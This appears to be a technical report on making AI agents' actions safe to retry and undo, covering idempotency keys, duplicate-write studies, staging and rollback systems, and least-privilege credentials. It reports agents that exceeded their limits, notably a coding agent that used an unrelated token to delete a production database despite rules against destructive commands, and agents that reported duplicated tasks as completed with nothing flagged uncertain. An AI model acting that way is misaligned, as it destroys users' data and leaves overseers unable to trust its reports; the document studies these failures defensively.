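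2. It sends the order with the key.
3. The supplier's database inserts the key into a table that accepts each key only once. It records the order in the same transaction, so it saves either both or neither.
4. The supplier stores its reply next to the key.
5. After the timeout, the harness sends the same order with the same key.
6. If the supplier's database already holds the key, the supplier returns the stored reply and creates no new order. If the first request is still running, the repeat waits for it. If the first request never arrived, the supplier executes the order now.

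The single transaction in step 3 is essential. In the design that *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes, a failed transaction removes the key along with the write, so a waiting repeat can safely proceed. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) found a flaw in software that saved a record first and completed the key in a separate transaction. If the database saved the record but its confirmation got lost, the software released the key, and a retry would have created a second record. The researchers found the flaw by reading the code and never observed a duplicate, but the kind of crash that could cause one occurred once in their tests.

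The key can also fail if the caller generates it incorrectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a key identifying only the user can merge two legitimate operations. Each new order needs its own key, which must be reused for every retry of that order. *Verified Tool Calls*, by Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, computes the key from the agent, the action, its arguments and a block of time. If a program recomputed such a key for a retry after the block had ended, the retry would look like a new order.

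Idempotency keys also expire. If a service deletes them after 24 hours, they no longer protect against duplicate writes when a harness restarts and retries two days later. AWS advises developers to pass along the original key, or one derived from it, when one agent delegates part of a job to another, so that the protection covers the whole job.

### Why checking first cannot guarantee one order

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves one proposition about checking before a retry and one about keys.

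Li's proposition about checking concerns a write, such as placing an order, that is not idempotent and accepts no idempotency key. The write times out at *t*<sub>0</sub>, and queries lag behind the database by up to λ. Suppose an agent acts only on what it can observe, and its rule always gets the order placed within a time *T* if the first request was lost. Li shows that the same rule produces two orders whenever the first request is still in progress and takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout.

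To see why, suppose first that the request is lost. The agent must send the order again to get it placed, so it does this by *t*<sub>0</sub> + *T*. Now suppose instead that the first request is delayed and will take effect after *t*<sub>0</sub> + *T* + λ. Until the agent resends the order, every query returns the same answer as if the request had been lost, so the agent resends it here too, and both requests take effect.

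A larger *T* doesn't solve the problem, because the first request may take longer still. If the delay has a known maximum Δ, the agent can wait until *t*<sub>0</sub> + Δ + λ and then check safely. Without a known maximum, it can avoid duplicates only by not sending the order again, even if the first request was lost.

If the service executes at most one request per key, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped, the agent can repeat a request with the same key until it gets a reply, and the order will take effect exactly once. All copies carry the same key, including late and duplicate deliveries, so at most one takes effect, and the reply confirms that one did. A reply must eventually arrive, and the service must not delete the key in the meantime.

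*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) turns the same reasoning into a rule for judging a single retry. A retry is justified if a valid key covers the original request, or if there is proof that the original had no effect and cannot take effect later. An empty order list is not such proof. A retry that meets neither condition is a mistake even if it works, because the same evidence could have led to a duplicate.

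### How often agents duplicate writes

Li measured this in LIMBO, a simulated environment with six services: social media posts, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Nine models carried out routine tasks, such as charging several customers for an invoice and notifying the finance team. Twelve fault modes covered lost requests and replies, late commits, double deliveries, half-finished batches and ordinary explicit errors. The study had 25,930 runs, some of them in the production harnesses GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI.

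A program graded each run against a ledger of everything the services had executed. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. In the main experiment, the instructions asked for every action to happen exactly once. These are the duplicate rates for six frontier models and two weaker ones (Li left the ninth model out of the pooled figures because it completed only 87% of its runs):

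| What happened to the write | What the agent saw | Frontier models | Weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| Executed, but the server reported an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| Executed 90 seconds after the request | Timeout | 56% | 70–71% |
| Delivered and executed twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models did well on lost replies because they nearly always read back before acting. Under late commits, the same habit led them to send the write again, at rates from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. For double deliveries, all eight models were within about one percentage point of each other, because the agent sees a success and only a key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate.

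Agents that waited before retrying a late commit did no better. All 123 that waited at least a minute and then resent the write produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using a service whose queries lagged, and they had counted the documented lag from the error message. The lag starts only when the write takes effect, and the agent cannot tell when that happens. Of the 84 runs in which the agent never resent the write, 99% ended with exactly one execution.

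Giving agents a way to check whether a write succeeded can lead to more duplicates. Frontier models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes when query results were up to date and 31% when they lagged, but only 13% when the service offered no query. Without a query, the agents asked a human operator in 87% of cases. The simulated operator could see what had happened and always answered truthfully. A real operator, such as a pharmacist answering by phone at 4 a.m., may not be able to do the same.

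The agents' final reports rarely revealed the problem. In 90% of the 1,279 runs with a duplicate in the main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed no action as uncertain. In the cold store example, the operator would read that the order had gone through and would not learn about the other 400 doses until they arrived.

Li also tested six of the models without the instruction to act exactly once. Duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Users who leave out this instruction can therefore expect more duplicates than the table suggests.

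### Keys, waiting and automatic retries

In the original set-up, only two of eleven non-idempotent kinds of write accepted a key. Li then gave four of the models a version in which all eleven did. The duplicate rate across faults fell from 28% to 4%, with no change to the models or their instructions. For late commits it fell from 61% to 9%, and for double deliveries from 74% to 7%.

Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with faults, and most of the remaining duplicates came from runs without one. In 432 retries after late commits, the agent reused the original key, and none produced a duplicate. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those retries produced a duplicate. In two cases, an agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both writes took effect twice.

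Waiting worked well when the delay was short and known. With every late commit arriving after 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking reached 99% exactly-once success, meaning that the task was complete and nothing had happened twice. Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Strategy | Exactly-once success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
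| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

The hour-long wait failed because some requests took more than an hour. The exact success rates depend on the range of delays Li chose, but any fixed wait can fail if requests can take longer than that.

Many programming libraries automatically retry a failed request without notifying the program that made it. When Li added up to three such retries, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a second write before any error reached the model. A retry budget limits how many duplicates these retries can cause but doesn't make the first retry safe.

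A protective layer in the harness can also increase duplicates. Li built one that attached keys where services accepted them, checked before repeating a write, and told the model that it would check. With GPT-6 Sol, the share of late commits that the model passed to a person fell from 12% to 3%, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model apparently relied on the check, which could not detect requests still in progress.

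Li's preregistered plan did not include the tests with keys on every write, and all the services were simulated. The overall rates also depend on how many writes accepted keys and how often each fault occurred, so they are not estimates for a real company. The contrast between a lost reply and a late commit is more robust because it follows from both the proof and the data.

### Three concurrent studies

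Li compares these results with three other 2026 efforts. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* used 81 templates for software tasks and showed five models the same timeout whether or not the write had happened. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. That is far above the 0.5% in Li's experiment, probably in part because Li's agents usually had a way to check and an instruction to act only once. Sun did not test delayed visibility or partial writes.

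IdempotencyBench, by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy, uses a hidden ledger much like Li's, but its reported results come from scripted agents instead of language models. It argues that the systems that execute the actions should prevent duplicates, and that prompts cannot. Li's results for late commits and double deliveries support that view, but the results for lost replies do not, because the choice of model and a single sentence in the instructions made a large difference in those cases.

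Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks before each retry and sends keys. They used one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and two tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced duplicates from 72% to 20% for activating a customer's account, and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. But they instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the gain over an agent left to its own judgement may be smaller. When Li reproduced the wrapper's check, it barely changed exactly-once success for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, which already checked by themselves, and raised it from 59% to 62% for the weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash.

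In a separate test by Mansoor and colleagues, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs and caused duplicates in 20%, while one that checked and then retried succeeded in about 72% and caused duplicates in 28%. There were so few runs that the difference could be due to chance, but it fits Li's finding that retrying after a check still carries risk.

### Model, harness or service

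Li estimated each factor's share of the variation in duplicate rates that a statistical model could explain. For faults that an immediate read-back resolves, the choice of AI model accounted for 53% and the service's interface contract for 30%. For late commits and double deliveries, the contract accounted for 81% and the AI model for 8%. The choice of harness hardly mattered. With the same models and faults, duplicate rates were 27% to 30% for the three production harnesses and 26% for a minimal one.

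Responsibility for preventing duplicates should therefore start with the service, because no caller can stop it from executing two copies of a request that has no key. Li recommends that protocols such as MCP define a standard argument for keys, a status query for every write, and published limits on delays. MCP already lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but only as a hint. In the business system that Pan and Hou describe, tools that change data require a key from the caller, and each tool's definition lists the fields that identify a repeat. After the write, the tool reads the record again and compares it with what the agent intended.

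The harness should create the key, save it and attach it to every retry. Leaving this to the model adds an avoidable risk. Liu and colleagues showed this by giving models a choice between a valid original key and a second, useless one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the other key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A harness that replaces whatever key the model supplies would remove the choice.

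The harness also needs a record of what it was doing when it crashed. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected crashes and other faults into an agent's software while replaying the same stored model responses. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the version with keys and a saved list of actions caused no duplicates, while each of three simpler versions caused 117. Xu then turned off the step that queries the target system after a crash. This still caused no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the write, the software could not determine whether the write had happened.

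A key therefore makes a repeat harmless, but nobody can tell from the key alone whether the order exists. If the cold-store harness restarts at 04:11 and finds an unfinished order in its list, it still has to query the supplier or resend the order with the saved key.

With this protection, Xu's full version handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when a fault prevented it from saving evidence of the result, because it marked no action as complete without that evidence. Xu used only 24 constructed cases on a single machine, so the slowdown could be quite different elsewhere. A cold store that places a few orders a night could easily tolerate the slower speed.

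The model's role is to detect when it lacks the evidence to act, ask a person, and name the uncertain action in its report. Some models in Li's study sometimes did this, but none did it reliably.

### When a service accepts no keys

Many services will not add keys soon. A harness cannot supply them on its own because, even if it records that it has sent an order, it cannot make the supplier ignore a second copy. In Li's original set-up, even an idealised harness that could detect requests still in progress reached only 87% exactly-once success, mainly because of double deliveries.

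Some services accept a conditional write, which takes effect only if the record still meets a stated condition. In a follow-up test with lost and delayed replies, Xu's simpler versions duplicated every new alert and every ticket update, but never a status change that required a particular earlier status. The first change altered the status, so the service rejected the second attempt. A supplier could similarly reject an order if the cold store already has an open one for the same vaccine.

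The harness could also search for the request itself. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a proposed set of protocols for communication between agents, requires a caller whose submission times out to query its status with the original request identifier before sending anything again. The reply can show whether the request is incomplete or never started, which an order list cannot show. Many ordering systems have a free-text field for the customer's own reference, and the harness could put a unique number there. This would make the right order easier to find, but if the search finds nothing, the order could still be committed later.

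If the supplier guarantees a maximum processing time, the harness can wait for that time plus the lag of the order list, then check the list and reorder if the order is missing. Otherwise somebody has to weigh the risk of a duplicate against the risk that the order never went through. For vaccines that a clinic needs in the morning, a second order may be the lesser harm, particularly if the supplier allows cancellation. For a payment or an email that nobody can undo, stopping is usually better than retrying.

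*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that ordinary software can make much of this decision. Fixed rules, based on what each service guarantees, safely completed 28 of 37 simulated cases, as many as a planning program that looked several steps ahead. Two small language models completed 9 of 58 runs when given only the evidence, and 30 when also given the planner's suggested next step. Both the rules and the planner relied on a complete list of the ways the simulated services could behave, which nobody has for a real supplier.

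Unresolved cases should go to a person, with enough information to settle them. Zhu and colleagues recommend including the original requests, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the actions still permitted. For the cold store, the message might read: "Order for 400 doses sent at 04:10:00, no reply. Not on the supplier's list at 04:10:20, but may still go through. Call the supplier before ordering again. Vans leave at 07:00."

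## Staging, rollback and undo

An order that takes effect exactly once can still be a mistake. Suppose a technician discovers at 05:00 that the shelf sensor reads four degrees too high, so batch B-1047 was never above 8 °C. By then the agent has quarantined the batch, ordered 400 replacement doses and emailed the clinic to say its delivery will be late. The quarantine is easy to lift, but the order may cost money to cancel, and the clinic has already read the email.

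### Transactions and sagas

A database transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do. Suppose quarantining a batch changes its status and adds a line to the quality log. If the database crashes between the two changes, it rolls back the transaction, discarding the unfinished work. Once the transaction commits, both changes are permanent.

The warehouse database can roll back only its own records, not files on another computer, a message on the clinic's mail server or a payment to the supplier. An agent's task also takes too long for one transaction. Databases often lock the records a transaction uses, which works well if the transaction lasts milliseconds. But an agent may spend minutes generating text between tool calls, and the loaders' system would have to wait all that time for the batch record.

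*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting long-running database work into a series of shorter transactions, called a saga. Each transaction commits separately, so other work can run in between. If the saga cannot finish, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for the transactions that have already committed. In the cold store, the system would compensate for the order by cancelling it and for the email by sending a correction. Because each step commits before the saga ends, other people can see and use its results before the system compensates for them.

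*POLAR* (2026) describes an agent system, SagaLLM, that prepares compensating actions when it builds a plan and runs them in reverse order if the plan fails. Reverse order makes sense when later steps depend on earlier ones, but it is not always safe. In the cold store, undoing the steps in reverse would mean promising the clinic an on-time delivery before anybody had released the batch.

### Four classes of action

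Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes according to what it takes to undo them:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Cold-store example |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading six hours of temperatures |
| Reversible | An inverse action that restores the earlier state exactly | Changing B-1047 from "available" to "quarantined" |
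| Compensable | A new action that leaves an acceptable result, at some cost | Ordering 400 doses, if the supplier accepts cancellations for a fee |
| Irreversible | No remedy exists, or it costs too much | Destroying the batch |

They argue that an agent's ability to change course depends on these classes, not its intelligence, because even a better planner cannot unsend a delivered email or reverse a settled payment. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it has practical consequences. A supplier can make orders easier to undo by adding a cancellation function, and the cold store can schedule the destruction of spoiled batches last.

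Zhai and colleagues also tested how far back an agent should go when a user changes a request halfway through a task. In 1,008 simulated runs, each change conflicted with something the agent had already done. Undoing the work back to the earliest conflict gave results about as good as undoing everything and starting again (3.07 versus 3.17 on a five-point scale). It discarded 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for restarting.

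Restoring an earlier state exactly is harder than the table suggests. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions: the system must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. The quarantine of B-1047 could fail all three. The batch may have been reserved for a particular clinic, and the system may not have saved that reservation. The cold store may allow only a pharmacist to release a batch. The vans may also have left without the batch, in which case changing its status back would not get the vaccines delivered.

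The two papers disagree about email. Zhai and colleagues call sending an email compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in their most severe class, even if the sender can delete the message. The content probably matters more than the tool, since a correction is enough for an email that gives the wrong delivery time but not for one that lists patients' names.

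Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes, using draft labels written with AI assistance. They labelled 333 tools read-only. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the most severe class and only 31 in the class for exact restoration. Sufi also rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. Only 75 of these ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. MCP's own labels are less detailed than these classes. They let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but don't specify how to undo an action, who may undo it, what undoing it costs or how long it remains possible.

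### Holding effects back

One way to avoid undoing an action is to delay it until software has checked the whole task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that does this for agents:

1. Cordon intercepts each tool call before the tool runs and assigns it to the current task.
2. It applies changes to a shadow copy of the agent's files. The agent's later reads use this copy, so it can continue working with its own changes, but nobody else sees them.
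3. It puts outgoing effects, such as messages and orders, in an outbox. Each entry includes the destination, the content and an idempotency key.
4. It records which results influenced which later actions.
5. At the end, it checks the changes and pending effects together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the organisation's policies. It may ask a person to approve a particular effect.
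6. If the task passes, Cordon commits the file changes and releases the approved effects. If not, it discards the shadow copy and cancels the outbox.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that checking each call separately would miss. In one of the paper's examples, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable, but together they could send the key outside the system. A filter that searches the message for the exact key would miss a disguised version, while Cordon can trace the message back to the logs.

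A faulty model might quarantine every batch in the cold store through a series of valid calls. A limit on the number of quarantines per task would stop this. Cordon has a similar rule for deletions, but its shadow copy covers only files and some settings, so a warehouse database would need its own shadow copy.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent committed a policy-violating effect in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt checks and output filters, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage.

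The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers built the workflows themselves. They combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk, and those risks closely match the rules that Cordon enforces. Each workflow also seems to have faced only one adapted defence, so the test does not show how many workflows a combination of defences would have stopped. Cordon does not appear to have succeeded by blocking everything, since it did not reduce the agent's success on samples of harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks.

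A second test compared Cordon with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon removed every leftover change, and the agent could resume its work each time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, largely because it ignores files it does not track, and none of the tasks could resume. With a cleanup command added, 12 of the 15 tasks could resume. The other three failed because Git had not restored the files' permissions.

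The final release can still succeed only in part. The supplier may accept the order just before the mail server fails, leaving the clinic uninformed. After a crash, Cordon resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not complete. Otherwise, it leaves the case for review. *When AI Agents Commit* notes that combining an outbox with duplicate detection does not guarantee exactly-once effects across different kinds of systems.

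### Preparing the undo before the write

Some systems cannot work from a shadow copy. An engineer who repairs a running group of servers has to make a change and see how they respond before choosing the next step. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore let most writes take effect immediately but require each tool that writes to have three parts:

- **Prepare** saves everything that the undo will need.
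- **Execute** makes the change.
- **Reverse** is a script that restores the earlier state.

The order matters because a write can destroy the information needed to undo it. After a command deletes a database, no program can work out what the database contained, so the prepare step must copy its structure and rows first. For B-1047, the prepare step would save the whole batch record, including any reservation. A reverse script that only set the status to "available" would lose the reservation.

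Other systems leave the undo to the model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to find the right compensating call and its inputs, because the model could invent either. The risk grows after several retries, when the model has a longer and more confusing history to interpret.

Logging an agent's actions does not replace preparing ways to undo them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on workflows in which a write succeeded but its confirmation was lost. Without this fault, the agents completed 83.5% of runs. In those cases, they recovered from the fault 42.8% of the time with simple retries and 43.9% with a program that logged every action. The researchers deliberately gave that program no inverse actions and no way to query the remote service, so it usually had to retry too.

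Sah and colleagues also list a fault during the undo as a separate kind of failure, though they did not test it. Cancelling the vaccine order is itself a write to the supplier's system. Like the order, it can time out or arrive late, so it needs its own idempotency key and read-back.

Writing three-part tools by hand takes a lot of work, and CoAgent gives this job to a separate AI agent that can read the target system but not change it. Over 71 server-maintenance tasks, this agent built 25 tools and found a working reverse script for each of the 12 that made changes. The agents using these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that could run any command. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the guidance agents got from the list of tools, not to the reverse scripts.

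Sending an email and making a payment have no reverse script. CoAgent marks such tools as unrecoverable and makes their calls wait.

### Several agents and the same records

Changes are harder to undo when several agents work at once. Suppose the stock record lists 1,000 doses. One agent removes 400 spoiled doses while another removes 100 for a delivery. If both read 1,000 before either writes, the final figure is 600 or 900 instead of 500.

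Giving each agent its own records to change does not prevent conflicts between agents. Lyu and colleagues demonstrated this with two agents working on a group of servers. One repaired three services that were running a faulty program version, and the other created a test copy of one of those services. The repair agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read the version before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy ran the faulty version. Neither agent had changed the other's records, and running them one after the other in either order would have avoided the fault.

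Databases are designed for serialisability, which means that running jobs at the same time gives the same result as running them one at a time in some order. Two traditional methods achieve this, but both are slow for agents. With locks, an agent that has read many records can block everyone else for minutes, and two agents can each wait for the other forever. With abort-and-retry, an agent works without waiting for others, but it must discard all its work and restart if another agent has changed something it read.

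CoAgent instead ranks the agents before they start. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has already read, the software sends the lower-ranked agent the new value. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work. If two writes to the same record arrive in the wrong order, the software can use the reverse script to undo the one that came too early, then apply both in the right order. An email or payment waits until every higher-ranked agent has finished.

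Lyu and colleagues compared the methods on ten pairs of tasks, with ten trials per pair:

| Method | Speed relative to one agent at a time | Computing cost in tokens, relative to one at a time | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | 1.04× | Higher | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort-and-retry | 0.93× | 1.83× | 0.95 restarts per trial |
| CoAgent | 1.4× | 1.15× | An agent misjudged a notification in 5 of 100 trials |

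Without coordination, 13% of trials ended correctly. The researchers designed the pairs to conflict, so ordinary work would probably go wrong less often. CoAgent's correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running one agent at a time. The remaining errors came from agents that received a notification but wrongly decided it did not affect them, so the guarantee depends partly on the model's judgement.

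### How common rollback is

Few agent systems have anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded or what resources it required.

The figure of 27 is approximate. In a check of 236 works, at least one of two coders labelled 19 as involving rollback, but both did so for only 11. The survey also doesn't cover every work, although its targeted searches for rollback and related topics should have raised the count. The 27 include systems that restore an agent's memory, systems that compensate for a half-finished task and systems that undo effects in the outside world. Ding and colleagues believe the last group, which matters most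 for orders and payments, is even rarer than the total suggests.

Software in commercial use may not handle rollback much better. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) identifies rollback as the part of its design where current production systems fall furthest short.

### What undo cannot repair

A rollback can destroy other people's work. Suppose the agent saves a copy of the record for B-1047 at 04:00 and quarantines the batch, and a pharmacist adds a note about damaged packaging at 04:40. Restoring the saved copy at 05:00 would delete the note. Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with text files: restoring a saved copy erased someone else's later edits. In a database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that another user had since added. A check against the database's original state would still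 have passed, because the table didn't exist before the agent started.

A safer method compares the original version, the agent's version and the current one, and removes only the agent's changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, this preserved later edits to paragraphs the agent had not changed. When the edits overlapped, the program left the conflict unresolved, which is the right response when it has no basis for choosing which change to keep.

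Rolling back a database also does not change what people and programs have already read. CoAgent can notify other agents it manages, but not a clinic manager who has read the email and cancelled the morning's appointments. The agent's own context can be out of date too. If the harness lifts the quarantine without telling the model, the context still contains the result "quarantined", and the model may repeat it to the operator. If the harness deletes that part of the context, the model may make the same mistake again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent returns to an earlier state with a short lesson about what went wrong.

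Holding work back also has drawbacks. Cordon's average task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds when every risky task needed approval, and a pharmacist who takes ten minutes to answer would add far more. An order in an outbox does not reserve stock, so the supplier may sell the last doses to someone else. If the order waits for an hour, the price or the need for it may also change, so the system should check again just before release.

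Delaying a quarantine is dangerous because, while the change exists only in a shadow copy, the loaders still see B-1047 as "available" and may put it on a van. The cold store should therefore commit the quarantine immediately and hold back the order and the email. The quarantine is protective and usually easy to reverse.

None of these methods detects a wrong decision based on plausible data. If the sensor is stuck at 5.0 °C while the shelf warms to 9.4 °C, the agent may approve the spoiled batch for delivery. The batch number is real, the agent has permission and no policy forbids the action, so a system like Cordon would commit it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Cordon does not guarantee correct decisions. Undo helps only if somebody discovers the mistake in time, because restoring the database record would not help patients who have already received the vaccines. CoAgent deletes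 its saved copies once the agent commits, but the cold store could keep its copies until the vans leave at 07:00 and have a loader check each batch with a separate thermometer before then.

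## Permissions and destructive commands

The damage a model's mistake does depends on what the receiving system permits. Suppose the cold-store agent tries to clear a database error by deleting the table of batches. If the warehouse database allows the agent only to read records and change a batch's status, it rejects the command, and the mistake only adds a line to an error log. If the agent has administrator rights, the database deletes the table.

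### Credentials, scope and least privilege

A credential, such as a password or a token, shows that a program may use a system. A token is a long string of characters sent with each request. Many tokens work for whoever holds them, and the system does not check who presents them or why. These tokens resemble what Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called a capability, an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access.

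A credential's scope is the set of things it permits. Scope can limit which resources a program reaches, which operations it performs on them and how long the permission lasts. NIST's *least privilege* defines the principle of that name as restricting users and programs to the minimum access they need for their assigned tasks.

The cold-store agent needs to read temperatures, change a batch from "available" to "quarantined", and place orders of up to 1,000 doses. It does not need to release or delete a batch, so its credential should permit neither. With these permissions, a faulty model could still quarantine every batch in the building, but it could not put a spoiled one back on sale.

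Engineers also separate test environments from production, the live system that customers depend on. A test or staging environment is a copy in which mistakes should do no harm. The separation holds only if a credential for one environment doesn't work in the other. The environment field described earlier relies on the model to fill it in correctly in each tool call, but a test-only credential fails in production whatever the model writes.

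### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

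Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by its employee Abdelwahab, confirms the command and the stored token. The token was valid, so Railway's programming interface (API) ran the request as it would have run one from a deployment script. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but a program that sent `volumeDelete` to the API had no such grace period.

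The backups appeared to have been deleted along with the volume. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

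Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab writes that the old API path had deleted the backups' entries along with the volume, which made the backups look unavailable on screen. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the restoration took 30 minutes from the time Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, connected with Crane. Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without Railway telling him whether recovery was possible, so most of the disruption came from not knowing that a usable copy existed.

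Railway then changed the API to match the dashboard. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, volume deletions over the API now take effect only after 48 hours. The company also delays deleting the backups.

Crane writes that every Railway token was "effectively root", with unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that customers could already limit a token to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the screen for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, and Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token limited to that environment might still have been able to delete the database there.

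Written rules also prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model produced this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the command. Crane's conclusion does not depend on it. He argues that a system prompt is only advice, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

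### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, was interrupted in December 2025. Two explanations became public the following February.

The first account came from the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter. According to Engadget's summary, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent determined that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times the engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention".

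Amazon blamed the interruption on user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result, and told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. The company described the event as brief and limited to one service in one of its 39 regions, with no customer inquiries. Amazon added that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it acts, but that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

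The accounts agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region in December and that an AI tool was in use. They don't conflict on permissions either, since an agent could delete the environment only if its role allowed that. Amazon afterwards made peer review by a second engineer mandatory for access to production, so probably nobody else had to approve the change when it was made.

Amazon and the newspaper disagree on whether the agent's decision or the role caused the outage, and Amazon also denies the newspaper's claim of a second AI-related outage. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that an agent had deleted the environment.

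Both explanations of the December event can be true. The role allowed the tool to delete the environment, and if the newspaper's sources are right, the deletion was the tool's decision. Amazon has a good argument that an engineer with the same role could have caused the same damage, but that does not show that an engineer would have chosen to delete the environment. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Amazon's review of the incident is internal.

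In March, Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". The reference was removed before the meeting where staff were to discuss the incidents. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

### 290 reports of file damage

Two well-known incidents are weak evidence of what usually goes wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues (205), and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm by the agent, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing harm. The researchers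 labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

Of the 207 incidents and attacks, 44% involved overwriting files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the agent's project. In 68% of the cases where the reports made the agent's reaction clear, it carried on as if nothing had happened. Of the losses for which the reports described recovery, 40% were at least partly permanent.

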